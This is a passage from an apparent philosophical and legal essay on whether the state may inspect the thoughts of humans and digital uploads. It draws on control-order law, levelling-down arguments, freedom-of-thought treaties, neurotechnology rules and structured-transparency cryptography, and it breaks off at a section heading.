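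The home secretary, Charles Clarke, accepted that any new measures had to apply equally to nationals, and he proposed control orders for suspects of any nationality. The orders could impose curfews and electronic tags and restrict a suspect's movements, contacts and internet use. Clarke acknowledged "a very substantial increase" in the state's executive powers over British citizens. RUSI's *The debate on control orders* quotes a Labour politician who thought it the largest in 300 years. Parliament passed the *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005* within three weeks of the bill's introduction.

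The new law made British suspects worse off, because the state could now restrict them without a trial, but it made foreign suspects better off by replacing prison with milder controls. Several details suggest that including citizens helped to bring this about, as Jackson would have predicted. In February 2004, while the power still covered only foreigners, Clarke's predecessor had written that detaining British citizens in the same way would be "a very grave step" (quoted in Barder 2005, *From prison to house arrest*). The government gave up imprisoning foreign suspects under the power once it had to treat citizens the same way.

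Clarke's bill still allowed house arrest, although the police and security services had advised him that depriving suspects of their liberty was valuable but not "strictly required" at the time (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2005). *Terror order plans pass to Lords* (LCCSA, 2005), a news item from an association of London solicitors, reports that a rebellion by Labour MPs cut the government's majority to 14 in one vote. By then, Clarke had conceded that judges should have the final say on house arrest. The UK government later reported that it had made no orders severe enough to breach the right to liberty.

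The court's ruling explains some of this. The judges had found detention disproportionate as well as discriminatory, which would have pushed the government towards something milder even if it had kept restricting only foreigners. And few voters can have expected to receive a control order. Anderson counts 52 people who received one in nearly seven years, all men whom ministers suspected of Islamist terrorism. He also judges that control orders caused less resentment than measures such as stop-and-search powers, which affected far more people. Compulsory brain monitoring would affect everybody, so if it were intrusive enough to notice, it would probably provoke more resistance than either.

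Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in the majority, had said he did not want to give the impression that the government could fix the problem just by extending detention to citizens, because he thought such a power incompatible with the constitution "in any form". An opposition peer read out the passage in the debate on the bill. People who oppose any inspection of thought can make the same objection to monitoring biological humans as closely as digital persons.

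### A winner who gained nothing

Unlike the foreign suspects, who gained something from the British change, the claimant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017) gained nothing. Luis Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962 to an unmarried American father and Dominican mother. The law at the time made him a US citizen only if his father had already spent ten years in the United States, at least five of them after turning 14. His father missed the five-year requirement by 20 days because he had left Puerto Rico too soon. An unmarried American mother would have needed only one continuous year in the country. When the government tried to deport Morales-Santana decades later, he argued that the law had discriminated against his father.

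The Court agreed, but it ended the one-year rule for mothers in future cases instead of extending it to fathers. This would last until Congress chose a single period for everyone. The legal blog Take Care's *Morales-Santana and the Mean Remedy* points out that Morales-Santana lost and would have to leave the country, even though the judges had accepted his complaint.

Justice Ginsburg's opinion explains how the Court chose between the two remedies for unequal treatment, which are to extend a benefit to those who lack it or to take it from those who have it. Courts ordinarily extend the benefit, but they must consider what the legislature would have wanted, given how committed it was to its general rule and how much disruption a wider exception would cause. The one-year rule was a narrow exception to a general requirement of long residence. Extending it to unmarried fathers would have left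 the children of married couples worse off than the children of unmarried ones, which Congress can hardly have intended.

A court could apply the same equality test to a law that allowed officials to inspect only digital persons, and the result could depend on which group was the majority. If most people were biological, privacy of thought would probably be the general rule and inspection the exception, so the court would stop the inspections. If most people were digital and officials inspected them all, Ruth's privacy would look like the exception, and the court might well remove it.

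Ginsburg added that a person convicted under a discriminatory law can challenge the conviction no matter how the legislature later fixes the law. If the same rule held for digital persons, an upload imprisoned for refusing an inspection that no biological human faced might have to be released, even if the legislature later extended inspection to everyone.

### The levelling-down objection

Morales-Santana's case is an example of levelling down, which makes people equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Raising everyone to the same level of oversight can therefore level down welfare. Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection, though Temkin notes that opponents of egalitarianism had long relied on it. In *Equality or priority* (1991), Parfit directs it at people who think inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one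 respect better than one where some people are better off, which most people find unacceptable.

Some invented numbers for how well each woman's life goes show when the objection applies.

| Policy | Ruth | The upload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect only the upload | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Inspect both, with no other effect | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Inspect both, and voters insist on gentler inspection | 8 | 8 | 16 |
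| Inspect both, and prevent attacks that would have harmed both | 11 | 11 | 22 |

If inspecting both has no other effect, Ruth loses 4 and the upload gains nothing. A moderate egalitarian can say that this is worse overall and better only in terms of equality. Parfit (2012) finds this reply insufficient because he thinks we should reject a theory if its claims about which facts can make an outcome better are implausible, even if its overall verdicts are sensible.

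Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends egalitarianism, replies in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection rests on a false principle. He calls this principle the Slogan, and it holds that one situation can be worse or better than another only if it is worse or better for someone. It seems bad when sinners fare better than saints, for example, even if this is no worse for either group. Temkin also argues that anyone who accepts the Slogan must give up other ideals, including freedom, rights and virtue. Ramsay disagrees, arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be explained by how they affect people, but that equality of outcome cannot.

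Even if Temkin is right, he has shown only that equality has some value. Ruth could agree that monitoring her improves the world in one respect and still say that a loss of 4 far outweighs that improvement.

The objection does not apply when monitoring Ruth also leads to gentler inspection or greater safety, because then somebody gains. If voters insist on gentler inspection, Ruth loses 2, the upload gains 2 and the total stays at 16. Parfit's own Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, favours that change. If monitoring prevents enough attacks, both women gain, and security justifies it without any appeal to equality.

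The upload might gain a little even without these effects. A law that lets officials inspect only digital persons marks them as suspects, and ending that insult could matter to her. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar reason for ruling on Morales-Santana's complaint even though its remedy would not help him. It said that discrimination itself perpetuates stereotypes.

But inspecting neither woman would also end the insult. If inspection protected nobody, stopping it would put both women at 10, which is as equal as 6 and 6 and much better. Equality therefore gives no reason to prefer inspecting both to inspecting neither. Any such reason has to come from the good that inspection does, and if all of that good comes from inspecting servers, inspecting Ruth only makes her burden equal to the upload's.

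Parfit distinguishes egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself from those who object to it only because it is unjust. The second group can avoid the objection, since they need not say that lowering Ruth to 6 makes the outcome better in any respect. They object that the state has treated the upload unfairly. But it is hard to see how the state makes amends to the upload by doing something to Ruth that it would otherwise have no reason to do.

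### What would have to be equal

A law could easily give officials the same power over both women, but they could still use it on very different people. The British law allowed control orders against any suspect. Anderson reports that everyone under an order was foreign in 2005, when the orders began, and British by 2011, when they ended. In 2012, nine of the ten men under the milder measures that followed were British (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2013).

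A state could instead try to expose the same share of each person's thoughts. This is closer to what makes inspection a burden, but digital persons may live much faster than humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time, not clock time, is the right measure of how much a fast mind gains from living longer. Subjective time also seems to be the right measure of how much privacy it loses. At a thousandfold speed-up, an hour's recording from the upload's server would cover nearly 42 days of her life, compared with one hour of Ruth's. If officials took one snapshot of each woman every day, the upload would live more than two and a half subjective years between snapshots.

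Copies complicate the calculation further, because an official who reads one of a thousand recent copies learns most of what the other 999 remember. The official also learns most of what Ruth remembered when she was copied, including her childhood and her grudge against her former employer. Ruth's exemption is therefore incomplete, and she has her own reason to want limits on what officials may read in the upload.

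If scanners could recover only a small part of what goes through Ruth's mind, equal exposure would mean limiting the upload's inspector to a similarly small part of the upload's mind. Such a rule would at first limit searches of servers, but would permit closer inspection of everyone as brain scanners improved.

Officials could also try to make inspection feel equally intrusive to both people. The upload might not notice a search of a saved copy of her state, whereas Ruth would feel the device on her head, so officials might have to search the upload far more or compensate Ruth. Manufacturers could exploit this standard by building digital persons who do not mind inspection. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar concern about informed consent, which they warn does not reliably protect minds engineered to give it. Officials could then read everything these digital persons thought without making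 them feel any more intruded upon than Ruth.

Exposure per hour of lived time seems the best of these measures because it tracks how much of a person's thinking other people learn. But it does not guarantee the political restraint Jackson hoped for, because voters may not resist burdens they don't notice.

### Harm done by thinking alone

The argument assumes that there is no other relevant difference between digital persons and biological humans. Mind crime may be an exception, since a digital mind could harm someone merely by thinking, whereas a human thought harms nobody until its owner acts. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a digital actor who prepares to play a suffering character by building an inner model of that character. The model might really suffer while the actor feels nothing, so inspecting the actor's mind would be closer to searching for a victim than to reading private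 thoughts.

This difference is relevant, but it isn't one of substrate, and it doesn't separate Ruth from her upload, who has the same functionality. When Ruth imagines poisoning a colleague, the imagined colleague is presumably not conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that consciousness depends on the right computation and not on what carries it out, so on their view the colleague her upload imagines isn't conscious either. Mind crime is a danger in minds with enough capacity to contain another mind, which might include a very large AI or an upload who had greatly expanded herself.

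The upload could also run a separate mind on spare hardware, but so could Ruth if she owned or rented a powerful enough computer. An inspector looking for victims would have the same reason to check both women's machines, and could do so without inspecting either woman's thoughts. A law based on this danger would therefore depend on how much computing power a person controls. It would treat some digital persons differently from biological humans, but it could justify this by their computing power rather than by what their minds run on.

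Bostrom and Shulman's worry about AIs that violate privacy merely by thinking extends to an AI that could work out from ordinary clothed photographs what somebody looks like naked. People can imagine this too, but only by guessing. If accuracy makes the difference, then the difference is again one of ability, and an upload with ordinary human abilities would guess no more accurately than Ruth.

A plot against people outside the computer harms nobody until someone acts on it, whether the plotter is Ruth or the upload. Speed could still justify treating them differently. At a thousand times human speed, the upload could do in one second the planning that would take Ruth more than a quarter of an hour, which might leave the police no time to respond to anything the upload did. The state would then have a stronger reason to read the upload's intentions than Ruth's. But it could instead require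 the upload to run at human speed whenever she had access to dangerous equipment. She would lose some time, but her thoughts would stay private.

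## The case for keeping all thought beyond inspection

The equality argument supports compulsory brain scanning only with the premise that leaving both Ruth and her upload uninspected would be too dangerous. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the rest of the argument and conclude that officials may not read either woman's thoughts. The state could still watch what both women do, search their homes for weapons with a warrant, and punish them for preparing a crime.

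The main arguments for this view come from writers concerned with brains. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, defends cognitive liberty in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg, argued in *Freedom of Thought in the Age of Neuroscience* (2014) that lawyers should revive the existing right to freedom of thought, which courts have seldom applied.

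These writers do not all want an unconditional ban. Ienca and Andorno point out that most human rights, including privacy, are relative, so a state may restrict them when that is necessary and proportionate. Farahany also allows limits on mental privacy and reserves absolute protection for a narrower freedom of thought. Anyone who wants to ban all inspection of thought, whether in brains or on servers, has to take their reasons further than they do.

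### Ideas people try out and reject

People use thought to try out ideas that they later reject. Neil Richards, an American law professor, argues in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) that new ideas develop best away from public scrutiny. Ruth may find out that she doesn't want revenge by imagining the poisoned coffee, and a novelist has to plan a murder well enough to convince readers. An inspector who reads a mind at one moment may mistake an idea that the person is only trying out for a decision.

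This argument applies only to inspection that people know about. A secret scanner would leave Ruth's daydreams as free as before, though she would presumably still object if she found out. How much known inspection inhibits thinking is also an empirical question. The argument therefore supports a strong presumption against monitoring, but a large enough danger could outweigh it.

The argument applies equally to the upload, who thinks as Ruth does, but it might not apply to every AI with the standing of a person. Engineers could build an AI that never considers an idea it doesn't mean to use, and inspection would harm such a mind less.

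### Thinking is not doing

The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that nobody is punished for a thought, and prosecutors today must still usually prove an act as well as an intention. The law punishes some dangers, such as drunk driving, before they hurt anyone, and a settled intention to kill is also dangerous. The claim that thoughts harm nobody therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the rule.

In *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?* (2018), Gabriel Mendlow argues that the state may punish only what it would have the authority to stop by direct force. A police officer may seize the arm of a man who is about to stab someone. To stop a thought by force, the officer would have to forcibly alter the man's mind, which would violate his right to mental integrity. Since the state may not stop thoughts in that way, Mendlow concludes, it may not punish them either.

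Savulescu and Persson would reject this argument, because their God Machine does what Mendlow says no state may do. Even if Mendlow is right, his argument rules out punishing and altering thoughts but not reading them. Police who scanned Ruth, saw her fantasy and filed it away would not have punished her. To rule out reading, a defender has to go beyond principles about thought and predict that officials who find such a fantasy will seldom leave it in the file, which seems likely.

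Ulpian's maxim fits the upload as well as it fits Ruth, but it fails for a mind large enough to commit mind crime by imprisoning another person within its thoughts. An absolutist can reply that the victim has their own inner forum, and that freedom of thought doesn't include a right to imprison someone else. But an inspector might be unable to find the victim without searching the captor's thoughts. In that case, an absolute rule against inspection would protect the captor at the victim's expense.

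### Choosing what to reveal

Ruth might tell her sister about the grudge and keep it from her colleagues. In *Privacy* (1968), the legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that intimacy depends on this kind of choice, because being intimate means sharing with a few people what one is entitled to keep from the rest. Jeffrey Reiman objected in *Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood* (1976) that people tell psychoanalysts things they hide from their lovers, without becoming intimate with the analyst. He thought intimacy depends on caring. Fried's argument also has trouble ruling out a single discreet inspector, because Ruth can still confide in her sister and not in her colleagues if one official knows about the grudge.

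Reiman's own account of privacy comes closest to supporting an absolute rule, because the wrong it identifies does not depend on what an official does with what he learns. Reiman describes privacy as a social practice through which people acknowledge that someone's life, including her thoughts, belongs to her. On this account, even a perfectly discreet official wrongs Ruth, since he treats her mind as open to him. The account also explains why it would be wrong to use a scanner nobody had heard of. Persson and Savulescu, who doubt that there is a right to privacy, would not accept this account.

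The upload has the same claim if she, like Ruth, regards her life as her own. Neither woman can hide their shared childhood from the other, but each can withhold what she has thought since the copying.

### Nobody can stop thinking

Stopping a thought is much harder than staying at home to avoid cameras or keeping silent when questioned as a suspect. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they did. On average they thought of the bear more than once a minute. A rule about thoughts would be unfair, like a rule against sneezing, because people could not reliably obey it.

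Ienca and Andorno similarly point out that brain recordings may contain information that people do not know they are revealing and cannot withhold. But the same is true of fingerprints and DNA, which police in most countries collect. People's lack of control over what a scanner picks up makes it wrong to penalize them for it. To show that the scan itself is wrong, an absolutist also needs to explain why thoughts deserve more protection than fingerprints, and Reiman's account could provide a reason.

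The upload could ask somebody to pause her, and would then have no thoughts to read, but she would lose that part of her life. Pausing is therefore no fairer an option for her than a general anaesthetic would be for Ruth. An AI might have far more control over its thoughts than either woman, and so less reason for this complaint.

### The inner forum in human rights law

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state may limit how people manifest their religion or beliefs when this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. The article has no such exception for thought itself. The Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty, confirmed in 1993 that it permits no limits "whatsoever" on freedom of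 thought, and added that nobody may compel a person to reveal their thoughts. Governments cannot suspend this right even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, when they can suspend some of the treaty's other rights.

Privacy has weaker protection because Article 17 forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with it. Police who search a house with a proper warrant, for example, do not violate the treaty.

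The usual justification for the difference is that acting on a belief can affect other people, whose interests a court then has to weigh, whereas a thought affects only the thinker. Governments also gave up very little by agreeing to the absolute rule in 1966, since none of them could read minds. J. B. Bury observed in *A History of Freedom of Thought* (1913) that nobody can stop a man from thinking what he likes as long as he conceals it. Once a machine can reveal concealed thoughts, a state that keeps the rule may have to give up information it could otherwise get.

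The treaty protects "everyone", though its preamble refers to "all members of the human family". An upload could argue that she used to be human and has never stopped being the same kind of person. An AI that was never human would find it harder to rely on this wording.

### Whether decoding a brain enters the inner forum

A decoder is a statistical model that turns recorded brain activity into words, images or a judgement about a mental state. If officials may not force someone to tell them what she is thinking, it would be odd if they could use a decoder to take the same information without asking. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, supported this view in a 2021 report. He said freedom of thought includes the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them and not to have them impermissibly altered.

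Lawyers who read Article 18 more narrowly can reply that the Human Rights Committee based its ban on compelled disclosure partly on Article 17, which allows exceptions. They can also argue that "thought" means something like a conviction. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar article, expects a protected belief to have some "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance", which a passing wish to poison someone lacks.

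Another possibility is that freedom of thought forbids changing thoughts, while only the right to privacy restricts reading them. The UN Human Rights Council came close to this division in resolution 58/6, which connects freedom of thought with technology that might modify or manipulate thoughts, and privacy with the handling of brain data. If that division is correct, international law already forbids the God Machine absolutely but allows a state to argue for a scanner that only reads thoughts.

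Judges are under pressure to define an absolute right narrowly, because they cannot weigh anything against it once it applies. Suppose a headband can detect when a lorry driver is falling asleep. If every recording of brain activity intruded on the inner forum, no parliament could require the headband, however many lives it saved. Farahany avoids this result by keeping the absolute rule for thought in a narrow sense and letting states weigh the protection of other brain data against competing interests.

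That line seems sensible, but it will be hard to maintain because a recording that reveals only tiredness today might reveal silent speech in ten years, when someone runs a better decoder on the stored signal. A law that permitted the headband would therefore have to require the company to delete the recordings.

Ienca and Andorno thought that existing rights left gaps that new ones should fill. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Bublitz criticized a similar proposal from the Neurorights Initiative, arguing that it inflated the stock of human rights and treated the brain as more exceptional than it is. Bublitz's side seems to be winning, as the Neurorights Foundation, once a leading campaigner for new rights, has removed the call for them from its website. The dispute over Article 18 therefore matters more, because it may determine how much protection people's thoughts get.

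### Blood, bullets and brain tests

Courts have long had to decide what police may take from a suspect's body. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a doctor to draw a driver's blood over his objection after a crash, because the alcohol in it would soon have disappeared. The majority called this a minor intrusion and said it was not approving more substantial ones. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), Virginia wanted surgeons to put a robbery suspect under general anaesthetic and remove a bullet from beneath his collarbone. The Court refused to allow it because the operation carried some risk and prosecutors had plenty of other evidence.

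The European Court of Human Rights draws a similar line. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), it held that the right not to incriminate oneself does not cover blood, urine or other material that exists independently of the suspect's will. But in *Jalloh v. Germany* (2006), it condemned the police for having a doctor force an emetic through a tube in a man's nose to recover a small bag of cocaine.

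A brain scan need not be as risky as surgery or as brutal as the tube, so these cases alone would not rule it out. But it collects physical evidence to learn about the mind. The *Schmerber* majority warned of this problem with lie detectors, which measure the body but may really be a way to obtain testimony. They added that judging guilt from bodily responses, "whether willed or not", would offend the spirit of the constitutional protection against self-incrimination.

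In *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012), Farahany proposed replacing the division between physical evidence and testimony with four categories, based on whether evidence identifies a person, arises automatically, records something (as papers and memories do), or is an answer given aloud or silently. A brain scan could produce any of the four. Grouping memories with papers also reveals a risk in current US law. The Constitution's protection against self-incrimination does not generally cover the contents of papers a suspect wrote voluntarily, so it might not cover memories either if a judge treated them like papers.

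In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India held that forcing anyone to undergo lie detector tests, questioning under the influence of drugs, or the Brain Electrical Activation Profile violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. The last of these tests examines a suspect's brain waves for signs that they recognize details of the crime. The judges reasoned that the results are like testimony because the tests extract what a person knows, even though the instruments measure the body. They also regarded the decision to speak or keep silent as a private choice, and they refused to make an exception for a compelling public interest.

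Indian police may still use such tests on people who consent before a magistrate. The results are not evidence on their own, but a court may admit what police find as a result of a voluntary test. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), police also use a related technique called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling. A suspect wears a headset and listens to statements about the crime while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. Some suspects request it, hoping to clear their names.

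*Selvi* is a strong precedent against scanning suspects, but a weaker one against monitoring everybody. Protection against self-incrimination stops the state from making people help to convict themselves, but it may not stop a state that wants only to prevent attacks and promises never to use the scans in court. US law already works this way. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the government can compel testimony if it gives the witness immunity from the use of that testimony and anything derived from it. Against a purely preventive scheme, Ruth would have to rely on the personal liberty part of *Selvi* or on the inner forum.

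### What recent documents forbid

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, comes closest to proposing a ban on state compulsion. In report A/81/351, dated 27 August 2026, he recommends that states prohibit any compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the administration of justice. According to Inside BCI, the ban would cover lie detection, prediction, altering brain activity, and decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories. Courts would exclude brain data that officials obtained in violation of freedom of thought. Even a suspect's consent would need rigorous scrutiny, because people in custody are under pressure to agree.

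A UN human rights official, Claudia Fuentes Julio, presented the report to the General Assembly on 15 October. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) quotes the report's warning about treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness". The recommendations do not bind governments.

If states followed them, police could not scan Ruth as a suspect. But the ban might not stop a government from monitoring the whole population, because it could give the scanners to a public safety agency and say that it was not administering justice. Guterres also wants states to prohibit neurotechnology as a means of "any kind of social control", which would cover many such schemes. But he asks them to ban only "arbitrary or unlawful" cognitive surveillance, the same words that allow exceptions to privacy in Article 17. A government could argue that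 its own statute made the scanning lawful and that the threat of mass killing kept it from being arbitrary.

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation, which is also not binding, contains a similar gap. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that, under the heading of freedom of thought, the recommendation gives people the right to choose at any time whether anyone may subject them to neurotechnology. UNESCO's official summary also lists a prohibition on explicit and implicit coercion. Compulsory monitoring would violate both. Yet the same summary calls for states to require "explicit opt-in or a legal basis" before anyone collects brain data, and a law that ordered everyone to wear a scanner would presumably provide a legal basis.

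Other recent documents mostly concern companies and the data they hold. On 8 September 2026, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on systems that combine neurotechnology with AI. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group argues that protecting each person's data is too narrow, and that regulators should look at the whole infrastructure of devices, models, cloud services and business practices. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations, none of which is a ban on state compulsion. The closest would protect people from "disproportionate control" where brain data affect important decisions about them, which leaves room for control that a government considers proportionate.

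The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, studied 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries for a paper on brain data published in October 2026. LaCasse writes in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the firms had dealt with medical device regulators, but almost none had been in contact with data protection authorities. The recommendations LaCasse describes include clearer legal definitions, common technical standards and closer international cooperation. These would help companies understand their duties but would not prohibit police from monitoring people's brains.

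California's 2026 bill is narrower still and would restrict what employers do with brain data. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported that by 10 August the bill had passed the state Assembly and most of its later stages. UNESCO's recommendation is stricter about the workplace, where each worker would have to opt in and could withdraw at any time.

Rules on what data companies may collect and keep also limit somewhat what a state can learn. Guterres warns that governments could obtain recordings from gaming and wellness headsets, or that lawyers could introduce them as evidence. Police cannot get data from a company that never collected it or has already deleted it. But this protection is indirect, and a legislature that wanted universal monitoring could repeal the rules in the same law that required the monitoring.

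### Thoughts inferred from behaviour

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues that laws on brain data cannot protect the mind on their own. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) examines recent US state laws, most of which add neural data to an existing list of sensitive information. Solove thinks many of them define neural data too narrowly, because they cover the brain and spinal cord but not the nerves in the rest of the body. His more basic objection is that companies can learn a great deal about people's mental lives without recording any nerve activity.

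Research on personality supports him. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015) compared a computer's judgements of people's personalities, based on their Facebook likes, with those of people who knew them. The computer needed about ten likes to do better than an average colleague and about 300 to do better than a spouse. California's 2024 law on brain data would not cover such judgements, because it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information.

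Some critics conclude that regulators should stop treating brain data as special. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) recommends laws that restrict harmful uses, partly so that basic research can continue. The World Economic Forum (2025) published a similar case for rules that do not depend on the technology. UNESCO took a middle position by extending its recommendation to eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance when they reveal mental states.

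The difference is large for digital persons. The upload has no nervous system, so a law that protects measurements of the nervous system does not protect her. A law against using any record to work out somebody's private thoughts would protect both her and Ruth.

Absolutists about mental privacy can hardly forbid every inference about what someone thinks. Juries infer what defendants intended from what they bought, wrote and did, and someone who sees a friend slam a door knows that she is angry. If all such inferences were forbidden, courts could not prove the intent needed to convict a murderer. An absolutist who objects only to brain scans and searches of digital persons' servers has to explain why the method matters when the information is the same.

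The best answer is that people have difficulty controlling their thoughts. Ruth can choose not to write a threatening letter, and if she writes one, she has expressed some of her thoughts. She does nothing comparable when a scanner picks up a fantasy. This suggests drawing the line between what people express and what an instrument extracts from them. UNESCO's approach fits that line better than a limit at the skull does, since few people can control their pulse. The line would also forbid a server search. It doesn't fully answer Solove's objection, because someone who likes 300 pages hasn't chosen to reveal what a computer can infer from all of them together. Ordinary privacy law, with its exceptions, would have to cover such inferences.

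### One mind that could kill millions

Suppose the police have strong evidence that Ruth has hidden a weapon that will kill a million people tonight. She won't say where it is, but a reliable scanner could find the answer in her memory. An absolutist about mental privacy has to say the police may not use the scanner.

Human rights law already accepts a similar conclusion about torture. In 2002 a student named Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt. A police officer threatened Gäfgen with severe pain unless he revealed where the child was. Gäfgen revealed the location, but he had already killed the boy. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment and that the ban on such treatment has no exceptions, even to save a life. However, a painless scan is much less terrible than torture, so someone who would never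 torture Ruth could consistently agree to scan her.

Most of the arguments for mental privacy also fail to support refusing the scan. A million lives outweigh one evening's loss of freedom to try out ideas. The difference between thinking and doing would be a reason not to punish Ruth for her thoughts, but the police want to find a weapon she has already hidden. The scan is harsh because she can't stop thinking, but that doesn't make it worse than a massacre. Reiman's account comes closest to supporting refusal, since it treats her mind as hers whatever it contains. But her body is hers too, and courts let doctors take blood from it. If the danger were certain and the scanner reliable, refusing to use it would be very hard to defend.

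Absolutists can reply that real police never have such certainty. Henry Shue warned in *Torture* (1978) that artificial cases make bad ethics, because an exception written for an imaginary emergency will apply in ordinary cases. He thought anyone who tortured in a true emergency should have to justify it afterwards in court. Something like this happened in Frankfurt, where a court convicted the officer and his superior but gave them only suspended fines. A state could ban mind reading absolutely in law and still leave room for mercy towards an official who broke the ban for a good enough reason.

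That compromise cannot cover universal monitoring. An officer can break a rule in an emergency, but a government has to plan, fund and build a scanner for every citizen years in advance. The hidden weapon case also starts with a suspect and evidence against her, whereas universal monitoring would read billions of minds to find suspects. An absolutist who makes an exception in that case has conceded something like a search warrant for one mind, and can still oppose inspecting everyone else's.

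The compromise would protect the upload less well than Ruth. The upload's mind already runs on a machine that someone can open, so an official who thought the emergency was great enough could read it that evening without building anything new. Her protection would depend almost entirely on officials obeying the ban, while Ruth would also be protected by the practical difficulty of reading a brain.

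## Proposals to inspect less: narrow answers, forgetful inspectors and control of materials

An official who wants to know whether Ruth is planning a massacre doesn't need to learn about her debts or her opinion of her sister. Several writers have looked for ways to answer a security question without exposing everything else, mostly for phone records and trade secrets. If their methods also worked on minds, a state could hold Ruth and her upload to the same rule and still catch plotters without exposing either woman's whole mind to an official. A state could also leave both minds alone and guard the materials a plotter needs.

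### One permitted answer

A police officer who opens a bag to check for a bomb sees everything else inside. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out that a sniffer dog barks at explosives but reveals nothing about the letters or medicines in the bag. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the general aim "structured transparency". A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it.

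It is difficult to reveal one fact without revealing others, which Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. A customer who shows her driving licence to prove that she is old enough to enter a bar also reveals her name and address, because the doorman would not trust a date of birth cut out of the card. Once he has read the address, little prevents him from copying it, and an overseer who checks what he copies also learns it. A brain recording would bundle far more than a licence does, since a signal that might show a plot could also show moods, tiredness and passing thoughts.

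Cryptographers can avoid some of these problems by computing on data that nobody sees whole. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) explains how to do this by combining secret sharing with secure multiparty computation. Suppose two companies each hold a risk score for Ruth between 0 and 49, and the police may learn only whether the total is above 90. The first company splits its score of 42 into 17, 80 and 45, which add up to 142, or 42 ignoring the hundreds. It sends one number each to a court, a privacy regulator and a civil liberties group. Because the company chose the split at random, anyone who has only two of the numbers learns nothing about the score. The second company does the same with its score of 30, which it splits into 61, 9 and 60. Each organization adds the two numbers it received, again ignoring the hundreds, so the three sums are 78, 89 and 5.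 Together these would add up to 172, or 72 ignoring the hundreds, which is the correct total, although no organization has seen either score. By exchanging further messages, the three can compare the total with 90 and announce only "no", without revealing even the 72.

Any of the three organizations, including the court, can stop this search by withholding its numbers. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which the system runs only if several independent stakeholders permit it and each decision-maker sees only what she legitimately needs. If any two of the three organizations were enough to run a search, no single one could obstruct it, but two could secretly combine their numbers and read everything.

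Garfinkel sketches how a state could monitor a whole population this way. Companies keep their customers' data, and a government agency writes software to pick out likely criminals. An independent body checks that the software does not wrongly flag more than a permitted share of people. The companies and the agency then run a joint computation that gives the agency only a list of suspects, and the agency needs a judge's approval to ask for more. He thought the scheme infeasible when he wrote, partly because software could not identify rare crimes such as terrorism accurately enough. Computing time was another obstacle. Multiparty computation made training a deep learning system take about a thousand times as long, and at that rate a one-second search of the upload's thoughts would take nearly 17 minutes.

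Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million, so officials who could put one such question a day to Ruth's scanner would know a great deal about her in three weeks. The law would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers. It would also have to limit what the questions are about, since "Does she support the opposition?" needs only a one-word reply. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and say that anyone offered an ideal flow of information should ask for whom it is ideal.

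Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly hard to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. People might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, or its flaws might appear only after a period of normal use. Even if the system worked perfectly, other states might copy it without the safeguards.

Structured transparency might also leave the two women equally exposed, but only by giving the upload more privacy and Ruth less. The upload's mind already exists as data on a machine, so the method would reduce what officials could read. A scanner would have to record Ruth's thoughts before cryptography could protect them, and without the policy there would be no recording.

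OpenMined, a nonprofit to which Trask and several co-authors belonged, has built something close to this for AI systems. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), its infrastructure lets outsiders examine companies' systems without compromising sensitive information. The information it protects belongs to the companies. If one of those systems were a person, it would have a claim to be one of the parties who must consent to an inspection.

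### An inspector that forgets

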